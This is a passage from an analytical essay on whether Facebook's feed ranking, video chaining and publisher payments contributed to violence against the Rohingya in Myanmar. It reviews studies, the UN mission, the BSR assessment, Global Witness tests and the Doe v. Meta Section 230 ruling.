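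The evidence is better for video. "Video Time Spent in Myanmar", an internal document dated 12 November 2020, describes an investigation into a video by the monk Wirathu, whom Facebook had supposedly banned in 2018. Over 70% of the video's views came from chaining, in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. The document states, "We are actively recommending divisive and inciting content."

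The same document attributes 53% of all video viewing time in Myanmar to chaining, although another passage gives 40%, and Amnesty International does not explain the difference. The comparison is rough because views and viewing time are different measures. It suggests that the software recommended Wirathu's video somewhat more than the average video but did not single him out. Even so, chaining could show his sermon against Muslims to people who had been watching something unrelated, such as a cooking video.

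The document is the most direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar, but it describes Facebook three years after the army's campaign. The company launched Watch, its video section, worldwide in August 2018, so the 70% figure cannot simply be applied to 2017. Later evidence also suggests amplification. In 2021, a month after Facebook banned the military, the campaign group Global Witness found that the platform was recommending pages with pro-military posts that broke its rules. According to the activists, established disinformation publishers disclosed that by 2022 more than 90% of their views came from Facebook's recommendations and ranking.

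Before 2017, the people spreading hatred evidently believed that engagement would bring them a larger audience, and with hundreds of staff they had plenty of opportunity to find out whether it did. Rio found that accounts she linked to the military and Ma Ba Tha used clickbait headlines, tagged many other accounts, and asked readers for likes and shares. Both organizations also paid Facebook to promote posts, according to Rio, which would have bought them reach regardless of what the ranking formula rewarded.

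### Payments through Instant Articles

From April 2016, Facebook's Instant Articles programme shared advertising revenue with publishers in Myanmar, which gave them a financial reason to attract more readers. Facebook's ranking system helped determine how many readers an article got. A publisher with no interest in politics could try headlines about film stars and headlines about Muslims, and see which earned more.

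Hundreds of new websites appeared within a few months, according to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis*. MIT Technology Review reported that an operator could earn thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary. Rio told Amnesty International that some operators supported Aung San Suu Kyi's party, while others ran their sites simply as a business. The operators published claims that the Rohingya were having an abnormal number of children or that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques. One page with millions of followers and links to clickbait publishers posted a meme that read "don't stop until we kill them all" and asked readers to like it if they agreed.

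According to MIT Technology Review, Rio's research tracked the ten websites in Myanmar that received the most engagement on Facebook. In 2015, six belonged to legitimate news organizations. By 2017 only two did, and by 2018 none did. The number of Facebook users in Myanmar doubled between 2015 and 2017, and the new users may have had different tastes, which could explain part of the change. But the new websites appeared so quickly that the payments very likely contributed.

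The Instant Articles payments could have increased the harm even if ranking had treated every post alike, because they encouraged people to write more of whatever did well. Facebook's ranking formula affected which existing posts people saw. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds would therefore miss part of the effect, since both feeds would contain the same inflammatory articles.

The second claim is probably true of Myanmar before 2017, given how the formula worked, the experiments the employee described in 2019, and the later evidence about video. The size of the effect is unknown. Facebook was much better placed than outsiders to estimate it, by comparing how often people saw known hateful posts with how often they would have seen them in a chronological feed, but it has published no such comparison for Myanmar.

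### The UN mission's findings

In its 2018 report, the UN fact-finding mission said it had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had significantly contributed to tension and to a climate in which people became more receptive to calls for violence. After tracing several incidents back to viral posts, it called the link between hate speech and real acts of discrimination and violence "more than circumstantial".

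In its report, the mission judged the role of social media as a whole to be "significant". Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March 2018, when he told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". Many later accounts use his stronger phrase instead of the report's wording.

The mission did not examine ranking. Chris Sidoti, one of its three members, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information at the time about how the algorithms worked. Its findings therefore link posts to violence but do not show whether ranking made more people see those posts. The mission asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts and messages had led to violence, which suggests it did not consider the question settled.

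Its conclusion is easier to apply to riots than to the army's campaign. In Mandalay in 2014, a rumour spread on Facebook and a crowd gathered outside the teashop it named. In Rakhine, soldiers attacked villages under orders. Rio acknowledges that the events of 2017 are difficult to connect to individual posts, but argues that years of propaganda on Facebook had made the public overwhelmingly supportive of the military and so helped create conditions in which it could act. This is plausible, but showing that greater opposition would have restrained the generals would require evidence of what they feared from public opinion.

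### Threats as public displays

Matt Schissler, who told Facebook employees in 2015 that genocide was possible, at first saw the danger mainly as one of persuasion. In a 2014 paper, he warned that social media's "invisible algorithms" could create echo chambers and strengthen the justifications for mass violence. In *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), he argued that researchers had focused too narrowly on posts about the Rohingya, and that posts threatening members of the majority may also have helped make the violence possible.

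Schissler takes the idea of in-group policing from the sociologist Rogers Brubaker and the political scientist David Laitin. It means punishing members of one's own group to enforce a certain line towards outsiders. For example, a Buddhist who thinks the Rohingya should have citizenship can be frightened into keeping quiet, even if he doesn't change his mind. On Facebook, everyone who read a threat against one person could also take it as a warning. Schissler argues that people had to take these threats seriously, because nationalists might act on them and the authorities were unlikely to protect the people threatened. The authorities could also use the controversy as an excuse to prosecute the person under attack.

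The case of Htin Lin Oo, a writer and official in Aung San Suu Kyi's party, shows how this could work. In October 2014 he gave a speech criticizing people who used Buddhism to promote hatred. After a short extract spread on social media and nationalists protested, his party removed him from his post. In 2015 a court sentenced him to two years of hard labour for insulting religion, so anyone who agreed with him could see that they might be punished for saying so.

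The UN mission described a similar campaign against a human rights defender accused of cooperating with it. A post called him a "national traitor", and commenters called for his death. Users shared and reposted it more than 1,000 times. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. A contact at the company eventually got it removed, but months later the mission found at least 16 copies. Neighbours and taxi drivers told the man they had seen his photograph.

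Michael, the aid worker, had a similar experience in 2017, after he gave a journalist an interview about Rakhine. Someone posted a photograph of his passport, and commenters said he should be killed. Within hours the United Nations warned him to leave Myanmar.

These cases show that the threats were real and that many people saw them. Schissler does not measure how many people fell silent as a result, or whether their silence made the army's campaign easier. Ranking could have made the displays more intimidating by showing them to more people, but his argument would still hold in a chronological feed. K4DM's *Deadly Posts* (2025) describes a similar pattern since the 2021 coup, in which pro-military posts seemed designed more to show the regime's power and frighten people than to persuade them.

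If Schissler is right, surveys of prejudice measure the wrong effect, because they still count a tolerant person who is afraid to speak as tolerant.

### Statistical studies of Myanmar

In *When Facebook Is the Internet* (2024), the economist Tuuli Tähtinen tested whether places in Myanmar with access to Facebook had more conflict. She compared areas with and without mobile coverage, which she used as a stand-in for access because most people went online by mobile phone, particularly through the Facebook app. She found no association between access and the probability or intensity of ethnic conflict in the country as a whole. In the region affected by the Rohingya crisis, however, she found "suggestive evidence" linking access to a slightly higher probability of conflict.

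The 2021 version of her paper reported that access reduced conflict on average but might escalate it where ethnic tensions were particularly high. The later version found no average effect, which suggests that the national result depends on how the analysis is done. Both versions found signs that the area around the Rohingya crisis was different.

Her method measures access, so it cannot show what ranking added. It is also poorly suited to detecting a nationwide influence. Suppose posts in Yangon and Mandalay made the generals more confident of public support, and the generals then sent troops to villages with no mobile coverage. A comparison of places would attribute none of the resulting violence to Facebook, and could even make access appear to reduce violence.

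In 2018, Oren Samet, Leonardo Arriola and Aila Matanock surveyed 4,280 people across all 14 of Myanmar's states and regions, asking whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of another ethnicity or religion. Their paper, *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (2025), reports that Facebook users were less intolerant than people who did not use it. Among people who were online, those who used Facebook more often were no more intolerant than the rest.

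Facebook users in Myanmar were also younger, more urban and better educated, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference in tolerance. A survey taken once, after the violence, cannot show whether the same people would have been even more tolerant without Facebook. The survey is still evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that Facebook turned a tolerant public into a hateful one. Schissler objects that the study cites no research on how genocide happens, and notes that Meta's lawyers have made an argument similar to the study's.

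An experiment in Bosnia gives the sceptics some support. Researchers asked some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts during a period of remembrance for the war, and those who stayed on Facebook had warmer attitudes towards other ethnic groups than those who left. According to Reason (2021), the researchers thought that online contact and discussion might have helped, or that people who left Facebook heard mainly from their own group. The second explanation may not apply to Myanmar, where organized campaigns on Facebook spread fear of Muslims.

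Myanmar's military shut down mobile internet six weeks after the 2021 coup. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control* used the shutdown to test the effects of internet access, comparing townships with more and less access before and after it. Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25%, with larger declines where more people had been online. The study found no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Internet access evidently helped people organize protests, but this result is little evidence about 2017, when the army's opponents were not using Facebook for that purpose.

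### Rwandan radio and German refugees

The best evidence that propaganda can increase mass killing comes from Rwanda, the example Madden had raised with Facebook. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied RTLM, the radio station that urged Hutus to attack Tutsis in 1994. Hills blocked the signal to some villages but not to others nearby, so he could compare the number of people prosecuted for genocide crimes in similar villages with better and worse reception.

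Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 10% of participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of the effect on militia violence spread between neighbouring villages, as people who had heard the broadcasts drew in others who had not. Amnesty International instead cites his 2012 working paper for the claim that killings were 65–77% higher in villages with reception. The published nationwide estimate of 10% is a better guide to the station's overall importance.

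Even that estimate is disputed. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, concluded in 2007 that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its influence depended on the violence already under way. Rwanda also differs from Myanmar in ways that limit the comparison. Radio had no ranking system, and large numbers of Rwandan civilians took part in the killing, whereas in Rakhine soldiers led the attacks and armed civilians joined in. The Rwandan result makes it reasonable to believe that propaganda contributed to the violence in Myanmar, but it doesn't show how much.

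In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied Facebook itself. They measured weekly hostility to refugees using posts on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, and compared towns with heavier and lighter social media use. When hostile posts increased, attacks on refugees rose more in the towns with heavier use. That pattern could have another cause, such as news events that affected those towns more. But the link weakened sharply during internet and Facebook outages, whose timing attackers did not control, which suggests that Facebook use contributed to the violence.

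This is good evidence that Facebook can help turn hostility into violence against a minority. But the attacks in Germany were crimes by individuals and small groups, so they were more like the violence in Mandalay than the violence in Rakhine. An outage also removes all of Facebook, including private messages and events, so the study cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

### Experiments with ranked feeds

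Only experiments that change the ranking while leaving the platform in place can separate the ranking's effect from the platform's. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that gave thousands of consenting American users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content and fewer slurs than users with ranked feeds, but also more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, did not change measurably.

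The experiment supports the second claim for slurs but does not support the third. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the comparison feed may have been milder than usual. The people who got chronological feeds were also scattered individuals whose friends kept the ordinary version. The experiment lasted only three months, while the attacks on the Rohingya followed five years of campaigning.

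Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found stronger effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared what users saw in ranked and chronological feeds. Ranking by engagement amplified posts that were emotional and hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Apart from Facebook's internal tests, this is some of the clearest evidence for the mechanism in the second claim.

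In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Moving hostile political posts up or down changed people's feelings towards the other party by more than two points on a 100-point scale, which is a small change, but over a short period.

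The most relevant result for Myanmar may come from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues. They assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative opinions on several issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed. An experiment that switches ranking off, as the 2023 Facebook study did, could therefore miss influence that ranking has already had.

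If the same thing happened in Myanmar, ranking could have shaped whom new users followed in 2014 and continued to affect what they saw in 2017. But the X study found no significant change in hostility between parties, and none of these experiments measured violence. They took place in a country with many other sources of news, where users had been online for years. Facebook's influence could have been greater in Myanmar, which had fewer news sources and newer users, but nobody ran the experiment there.

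### Amnesty, BSR and the army

Amnesty International concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm the Rohingya suffered. BSR, the consultancy that Facebook commissioned, wrote in 2018 that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". But BSR also accepted that posts had been linked to violence, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

Amnesty applies international standards on business and human rights, under which a company can contribute to harm by making it easier or giving someone an incentive to cause it. The contribution must be more than trivial, and it matters whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The warnings Facebook received, its small number of reviewers and its payments to publishers all count under that test. The test doesn't require an estimate of how many people would have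 lived if the feed had been chronological, which is the kind of knowledge BSR said was missing.

Amnesty's factual claims sometimes go further than its evidence. It says the algorithms delivered hateful posts to the people most likely to act on them. Soldiers certainly used Facebook, and one infantryman wrote to his 5,000 followers on 26 August 2017 about the danger from "Muslim dogs". But no published document shows which posts the ranking system showed to the soldiers and villagers who took part in the attacks. BSR's caution also has a weakness. Its assessment did not examine the effect of ranking, as critics including Amnesty have complained, and leaving out the main mechanism would make the relationship hard to understand.

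The strongest reason to doubt that ranking made a large difference is the army's history. Samet and colleagues point out that it had carried out similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and 1991–92, long before anyone in Myanmar had Facebook. Each drove some 200,000 or more people into Bangladesh. In 2017 the army had the troops, the orders and a pretext. The International Court of Justice held in its November 2026 judgment that Myanmar had committed genocide. The generals might well have attacked even if every feed in the country had been chronological.

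Facebook shares responsibility with the army, whose commanders would hardly have had hundreds of soldiers work shifts on the platform if they had thought it useless. But the army's role affects the remedy. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer cited by Douek, argued that a flaw in a platform's design needs a different response from deliberate exploitation. Giving angry reactions less weight in the ranking would reduce the reach of rumours from anyone, while a secret military network has to be found and removed. Facebook needed to do both in Myanmar, because the network had been exploiting the platform's design.

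Facebook could change its ranking without proof that the ranking had led to killings. When staff discovered in 2020 that chaining was promoting Wirathu's video, the company switched off chained video in Myanmar as an emergency measure. Amnesty International found no sign that Facebook had done anything similar before August 2017.

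## Facebook's response from 2018 and the court rulings

Mark Zuckerberg testified before two US Senate committees on 10 April 2018, four days after he emailed Myanmar activists to apologize over the Messenger episode. Most senators wanted to discuss Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, but Patrick Leahy of Vermont asked about Myanmar. He described a call for the death of a Muslim journalist, which Facebook had removed only after repeated complaints from civil society groups, and asked why the removal had taken more than 24 hours.

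Zuckerberg replied that events in Myanmar were a terrible tragedy and that Facebook needed to do more. He said it was hiring dozens more Burmese reviewers because judging hate speech is hard without people who speak the language. He also said that Facebook would work with local groups to identify the people behind the hatred and remove their accounts, and that a product team would make changes specific to Myanmar. Fifteen months earlier, at the meeting in Menlo Park, activists had asked for engineers and for staff who understood the country.

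### The admissions and bans of 2018

In August 2018, the week Reuters published its investigation, Facebook admitted in Sara Su's *Update on Myanmar* that it had been "too slow" to prevent misinformation and hate. On 27 August the UN fact-finding mission called for Myanmar's top generals to be investigated for genocide. Facebook banned twenty people and organizations the same day, including the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and the military's television network. It had not banned a country's military leaders before. It removed 18 Facebook accounts, 52 pages and an Instagram account, which together had almost 12 million followers.

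The commander's page carried his name and stayed up for almost a year after he used it to deny that Myanmar had any Rohingya. Facebook could have found it without more Burmese reviewers and only had to decide to remove it. The military's hidden accounts were harder to find. The August removals included 46 pages and 12 accounts that posed as independent sources of news and opinion while pushing the military's messages. Facebook removed more in October, after *The New York Times* had investigated the network.

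Facebook made its fullest admission on 5 November 2018. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Alex Warofka (2018) wrote for the company that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. He reported that Facebook had hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages to review posts, one short of its target for the year.

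With about 20 million users in the country, that was one reviewer for every 202,000 users, roughly nine times the coverage of 2015 and about twice the worldwide coverage of mid-2017. If each reviewer judged 250 items a day, a quarter of the load former reviewers had described, the team could handle nearly 25,000 items a day and spend almost two minutes on each.

Facebook also changed the rules those reviewers applied and began removing false stories that could contribute to imminent violence, such as the claims about weapons in mosques that it had previously left up. Warofka said that when software flagged a post as graphically violent, or a comment as violent and dehumanizing, Facebook would show it to fewer people until a reviewer had looked at it. Previously, unreviewed posts kept their full reach by default.

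### Hate speech found before users complained

The company's favourite evidence of progress was the share of removed hate speech that it had found before any user reported it. Warofka gave this as 13% in the last quarter of 2017, 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 items in Myanmar. If $F$ is the number of items that the company found itself and $R$ the number it acted on after user reports, the share is

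$$\frac{F}{F + R}$$

For the third quarter of 2018, $F$ was about 40,000 and $R$ was about 24,000. Victoire Rio had estimated that Facebook was finding at most 3,000 such posts a month at the end of 2017, or 9,000 a quarter. Within a year, Facebook's own searches were therefore leading to at least four times as many removals.

The share is a poor measure of that gain because it also rises when user reports lead to fewer removals. Suppose half of the successful reports in the third quarter of 2018 had failed because the report button broke or the company closed them unread. $R$ would have fallen to about 12,000 and the share would have risen from 63% to 77%, even though Facebook would have removed 12,000 fewer hateful posts.

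Before Myanmar's November 2020 election, Facebook reported that it had acted on 280,000 items of hate speech there in the second quarter of that year and had found 97.8% of them itself. That implies user reports led Facebook to only about 6,000 of the items, a quarter of the number two years earlier. The published figures don't show why the number fell. Better classifiers may have been catching posts before anybody could report them, users may have given up on reporting, or Facebook may have been rejecting good reports.

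Posts that a classifier wrongly deletes, such as recipes for chickpeas, raise the share as much as threats it correctly deletes. A post can also count as found by the company after a million people have read it, provided none of them reported it first. The share omits hateful posts that Facebook never removed, so it does not measure recall. From November 2020 Facebook published a more useful figure, the proportion of all views that were of hate speech, but only worldwide. That figure was reassuringly low, at about ten or eleven views in every 10,000, but a country with 20 million users could have a much higher rate without noticeably changing it.

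### BSR's assessment

Warofka's post accompanied the human rights assessment Facebook had commissioned from the consultancy BSR. BSR worked on it from May to September 2018. Its staff read company documents, interviewed Facebook employees, and consulted about 60 people, including human rights defenders, activists, government representatives and foreign investors. BSR's staff went to Myanmar twice, once to take part in events Facebook had arranged. Facebook paid for the work, and BSR kept control of the text.

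BSR took its method from the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. It started with the rights listed in the main international treaties and ranked Facebook's possible effects on them, considering how many people each effect could reach, how grave and how likely it was, and whether a remedy could restore the victims to their earlier position. It also considered how closely Facebook was connected to the harm and how much influence the company had over it. Its priorities included security (people's lives and physical safety), privacy, freedom of expression and children's rights.

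BSR had good reason to keep its interviewees' names secret. Sixty interviews are enough to discover many of the ways a platform can hurt people, but they cannot show how common each kind of harm was. BSR said explicitly that its work was "not an audit" and that judging how well Facebook carried out its policies was outside its scope. Warofka, however, cited the report as acknowledging that Facebook was "now taking the right corrective actions". BSR could reasonably say that the company had chosen sensible measures, but it had not tested whether they worked.

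BSR made more than twenty recommendations, and Facebook's record on the main ones is mixed.

| BSR's recommendation | Facebook's reply, November 2018 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a stand-alone human rights policy | It was looking into one on content moderation | Policy adopted in March 2021 |
| Interpret the rule on violence more strictly for misinformation | Already done | Further rules after the 2021 coup |
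| Study how hate speech spreads in Myanmar | Partners were using CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts | Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 |
| Publish an enforcement report for Myanmar | It agreed on the value of more data and gave figures for hate speech | Occasional figures |
| Keep removed posts and give evidence to international investigators | It was preserving data from the August and October removals | First data to UN investigators in August 2020 |
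| Assess other high-risk countries | No specific reply | Assessments of Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia published in 2020 |

Facebook adopted its human rights policy almost six years after its board had asked shareholders to vote against one. It took nearly two years to give the evidence to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), whose head publicly complained about the delay shortly before Facebook handed over the first data. Facebook meanwhile resisted The Gambia's request in a US court for records of the deleted accounts, arguing that the request was too broad and that federal privacy law prevented disclosure.

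Amnesty International and other critics objected most that BSR did not analyze ranking. BSR mentioned that software ranks each user's feed, and it recommended studying how hate speech spreads, which is a closely related subject. But Facebook's engineers were best placed to do that study. An outside partner using CrowdTangle could see how many people had reacted to a public post, but not why the software had shown it to them.

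Another weakness is that BSR made both of its field visits to Myanmar, although by mid-2018 most of the Rohingya were in camps in Bangladesh. It interviewed some people outside Myanmar but did not identify them. BSR also wrote at length about users' lack of digital literacy and the country's bad laws, and concluded that Facebook could not solve the problem alone. That was true, but Facebook had been talking to activists about digital literacy since 2014, when it had one Burmese reviewer. BSR even recommended bringing #SheMeansBusiness, Facebook's programme for women entrepreneurs, to Myanmar, and Facebook readily agreed.

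### The coup of February 2021

On 1 February 2021 Min Aung Hlaing arrested the elected government and seized power. Three days later the army ordered telephone companies to block Facebook, because its opponents were organizing there. Facebook first reduced the reach of military pages, then on 24 February banned all remaining military and military-controlled accounts and stopped taking adverts from businesses linked to the army. In April it added a rule for Myanmar against praising or supporting the security forces' violence towards civilians. It also let users there lock their profiles so that strangers, including soldiers at a checkpoint, could see less.

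These steps took weeks, whereas similar ones had taken years before 2018. Facebook now had Burmese speakers, a product team and a list of military accounts. The decision was also easier because the army had overthrown a government that most countries recognized and had already blocked the platform, so Facebook had little access left to lose by offending the army.

Many of the army's supporters moved to Telegram, a messaging service with few restrictions, and used it to publish the names and addresses of opponents. A ban on one platform can therefore protect that platform's users without silencing the people making the threats.

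Activists in Myanmar credit Facebook with improvements since 2018, especially the extra reviewers and the removal of the military's network. They also oppose Meta leaving the country. Opponents of the army use Facebook to organize, raise money and publish evidence of attacks, and the generals have tried hard to keep people off it, including by blocking it. Withdrawal would complete that effort, though an executive in California might see it as the cautious choice.

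### Global Witness's tests

In 2021, Global Witness tested Facebook's recommendations in Myanmar by opening an account with no history, liking a page run by supporters of the military, and following the pages that Facebook then suggested. Three of the first five pages suggested contained posts that broke Facebook's rules, including ones that threatened or celebrated violence. The test followed only one path through the recommendations, so it doesn't show what a typical user saw. Still, a safer system would steer new users who show an interest in the army away from such pages.

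Facebook replied that it found 99% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before users reported it, and that its ban had made it harder for people to misuse the platform. Neither point addresses Global Witness's test, which found posts that were still up and that Facebook was recommending. The 99% figure covers only posts that Facebook had removed.

In March 2022, Global Witness ran a second test, this time submitting adverts to Facebook for approval. It wrote eight in Burmese, using hateful statements about the Rohingya that the UN mission had quoted in its report. Some of the adverts called for killing. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them.

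Adverts should be the easiest case, because the company checks them before publication and does not have to wait for a user report. Eight is a small number, but the result is informative. If Facebook's checks caught a share $c$ of such adverts, the chance of missing all eight would be

$$(1 - c)^8$$

At $c = 0.5$, the chance of all eight adverts being approved is one in 256. The chance reaches 5% only if $c$ is about 0.31 or lower, so the checks were probably missing more than two-thirds of adverts like these. This assumes that Facebook judged each advert separately. If a single fault let them all through, such as a Burmese classifier that nobody had connected to the advertising system, the eight approvals amount to one piece of evidence. Such a fault would still be worrying, because it would have let through other people's adverts as well.

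Three months earlier, in response to the Rohingya refugees' lawsuit, Meta had said that it had a dedicated team of Burmese speakers and had invested in Burmese-language technology to reduce harmful content. That may all have been true, but the test shows that such investments do not necessarily reach every part of a large company's product.

### The rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would remove fewer posts. The best-known change, ending the company's use of professional fact-checkers, applied at first only to the United States. Two other changes mattered more to Myanmar. Meta loosened its worldwide rules on hateful speech and deleted a statement in their introduction that such speech may promote offline violence. It also said that its software would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud,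 and that it would act on less severe ones only after someone reported them.

Meta's reason was that its software made too many mistakes. Joel Kaplan, by then its head of global policy, wrote that one or two out of every ten removals may have been wrong. Facebook had made such mistakes in Myanmar in 2017, when it suspended people for writing about beans and chairs. Meta kept its ban on incitement to violence, so a post calling for people to burn down a village still broke the rules.

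By waiting for complaints, Meta again relied partly on user reports to find hateful posts in Myanmar, where the reporting system had failed before 2018. That policy is reasonable where reporting works, but when Human Rights Myanmar reported 100 hateful posts that were still up in 2025 and 2026, Facebook accepted three of the reports. A single year's test can't show whether the new rules increased hate on Facebook, but it suggests that user reports are a weak substitute for the searches that Meta cut back.

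Amnesty International warned in February 2025 that Meta's changes risked contributing to mass violence again. In April the Oversight Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had first studied their effect on human rights. BSR's assessment was that kind of study, but Facebook commissioned it after the harm had occurred.

On 18 November 2026, the day before the genocide judgment, the activists used the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) to repeat their demands for better moderation in Burmese and minority languages, effective action against repeat offenders, and more openness about how platforms enforce their rules. They had raised all three issues before August 2017. The project also published a report in 2026 on how platform systems enable sexualized clickbait in Myanmar, where publishers had discovered a decade earlier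 that sensational posts made money. The project wants companies held to account and evidence preserved, but it does not ask the companies to leave.

### Doe v. Meta

In December 2021, Jane Doe 1, a Rohingya refugee, sued Meta in a California state court on behalf of a proposed class of victims, seeking at least $150 billion. She argued that Facebook was a defective product and that Meta had been negligent. Meta moved the case to a federal court, which dismissed it because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

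Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. The refugees' lawyers tried to avoid the statute by relying on the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent. The judges were not persuaded that Myanmar's law made social media companies liable, since the plaintiffs' own expert had found no case there involving one. Section 230 does not bind courts in other countries, which is one reason a lawsuit over the war in Ethiopia went to Kenya.

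The Ninth Circuit applies a three-part test. The defendant must run an online service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the harmful information must come from someone else. Everyone agreed that Meta ran an online service, so the dispute was about the other two parts.

The refugees argued that their complaint was about Facebook's design rather than its publishing. They relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court allowed a claim over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. The judges replied that the harm to the Rohingya depended on what people posted, whereas the danger in *Lemmon* did not depend on anything another user had written. Under the court's earlier decisions, "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even if the user has not asked for the content.

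On authorship, the refugees said that likes, comments and shares rewarded people for writing hateful posts. The judges called these rewards neutral because Facebook gave them to popular posts of every kind. They noted that the refugees had not plausibly alleged that the software treated posts against the Rohingya differently. Under this precedent, a system that promotes whatever provokes people is therefore easier to defend than one deliberately designed to favor certain posts, even if both promote the same ones.

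All three judges nevertheless thought their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, wrote that publishing should mean traditional decisions such as whether to print or alter something. She considered a recommendation the company's own message to the user, and would have let the refugees' claims go ahead if not for the precedents. She cited *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which another federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue after TikTok recommended a video of a choking game to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it.

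Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, also wrote a separate one agreeing that the precedents had strayed. But he doubted that Facebook counts as a "product" and thought the refugees would probably lose under California law even without Section 230. He also thought the court should wait for a case about modern, personalized recommendations, because in his view Facebook's 2009 software did not adapt to individual users. Berzon pointed out that the refugees alleged in their complaint that it did.

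The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, defends the result but rejects the judges' doubts. He argues that every publisher promotes some material over the rest, so a law that protected publishing but not recommending would protect little more than file storage. This is a serious objection to Berzon's distinction, since even a chronological feed puts something at the top. Berzon would reply that choosing a book for publication differs from promoting it to the readers most likely to be enraged by it. Lawmakers in 1996 had little reason to decide between these positions, because no service then ranked posts for billions of people.

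### The reporting tool and footnote 4

The refugees had also complained that Facebook's tool for reporting posts was only in English. In the main text of its ruling, the Ninth Circuit treats this as a complaint about poor moderation, which Section 230 bars. Footnote 4 cites *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), in which the same court held that a company can be liable for a badly designed reporting tool because it could improve the tool without having to monitor what users post. The judges held that the refugees had forfeited this argument, because their lawyers mentioned the tool's language only once in their opening brief and did not defend the point against Section 230 in their reply.

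A later Ninth Circuit panel read the footnote the same way. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc*, decided on 3 November 2026, a victim of sex trafficking sued over Instagram, which Meta also owns. The judges rejected her claims about recommendations, age checks and missing warnings, but let her pursue the claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking and get a prompt response. Meta cited the Rohingya case in its defence, and the judges answered that the refugees had forfeited the argument there. The decision does not bind later panels, and the judges left the lower court to decide whether California law recognizes such a claim.

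This may be the most important legal point in the case for companies that ignore warnings. Courts following these rulings may consider whether a person threatened by a rumour could report it to Meta, but they will not consider whether Meta should have ranked the rumour lower. The plaintiff would therefore not have to prove the hardest fact, which is how many more people saw a post because of ranking. She would still need to show that a working reporting tool would have prevented harm to her.

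The refugees' version also had a factual problem, because they alleged that the reporting tool was in English "at all relevant times" when Facebook had a Burmese menu by 2015. Their lawyers could have made a stronger argument from the menu's faults, such as garbled text and reports that reached reviewers without the offending words.

### The request for a rehearing

The refugees asked for a rehearing *en banc*, in which eleven Ninth Circuit judges can overturn precedents that bind a three-judge panel. Meta opposed the request in June 2026, arguing that the court did not need to revisit its reading of Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. By 1 November the court had not agreed to rehear the case. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026) lists only cases that the judges have agreed to rehear, so the case's absence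 from it does not show whether the court had refused the petition or had yet to decide. On 3 November, the panel in the Instagram case cited the April ruling as good law.

A rehearing might change the law without helping the refugees. Goldman notes that the lower court dismissed their case as too late, and the appeal panel never ruled on whether that was right. Even if eleven judges narrowed Section 230 on rehearing, the plaintiffs would still have to show that a suit filed in 2021 over events that began in 2012 was filed on time. Goldman thinks the panel should have decided that question without ruling on Section 230. His criticism is persuasive as a matter of judicial restraint, though Meta had raised the Section 230 defence from the start.

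### The submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In January 2025, Amnesty International and its partners asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether Meta had misled its investors about Myanmar. Section 230 offers Meta little protection here because the statements in question are its own, not its users'. The commission would have to decide whether Meta made false or misleading statements that a reasonable investor would have considered important, but not how many people died because of Facebook's ranking.

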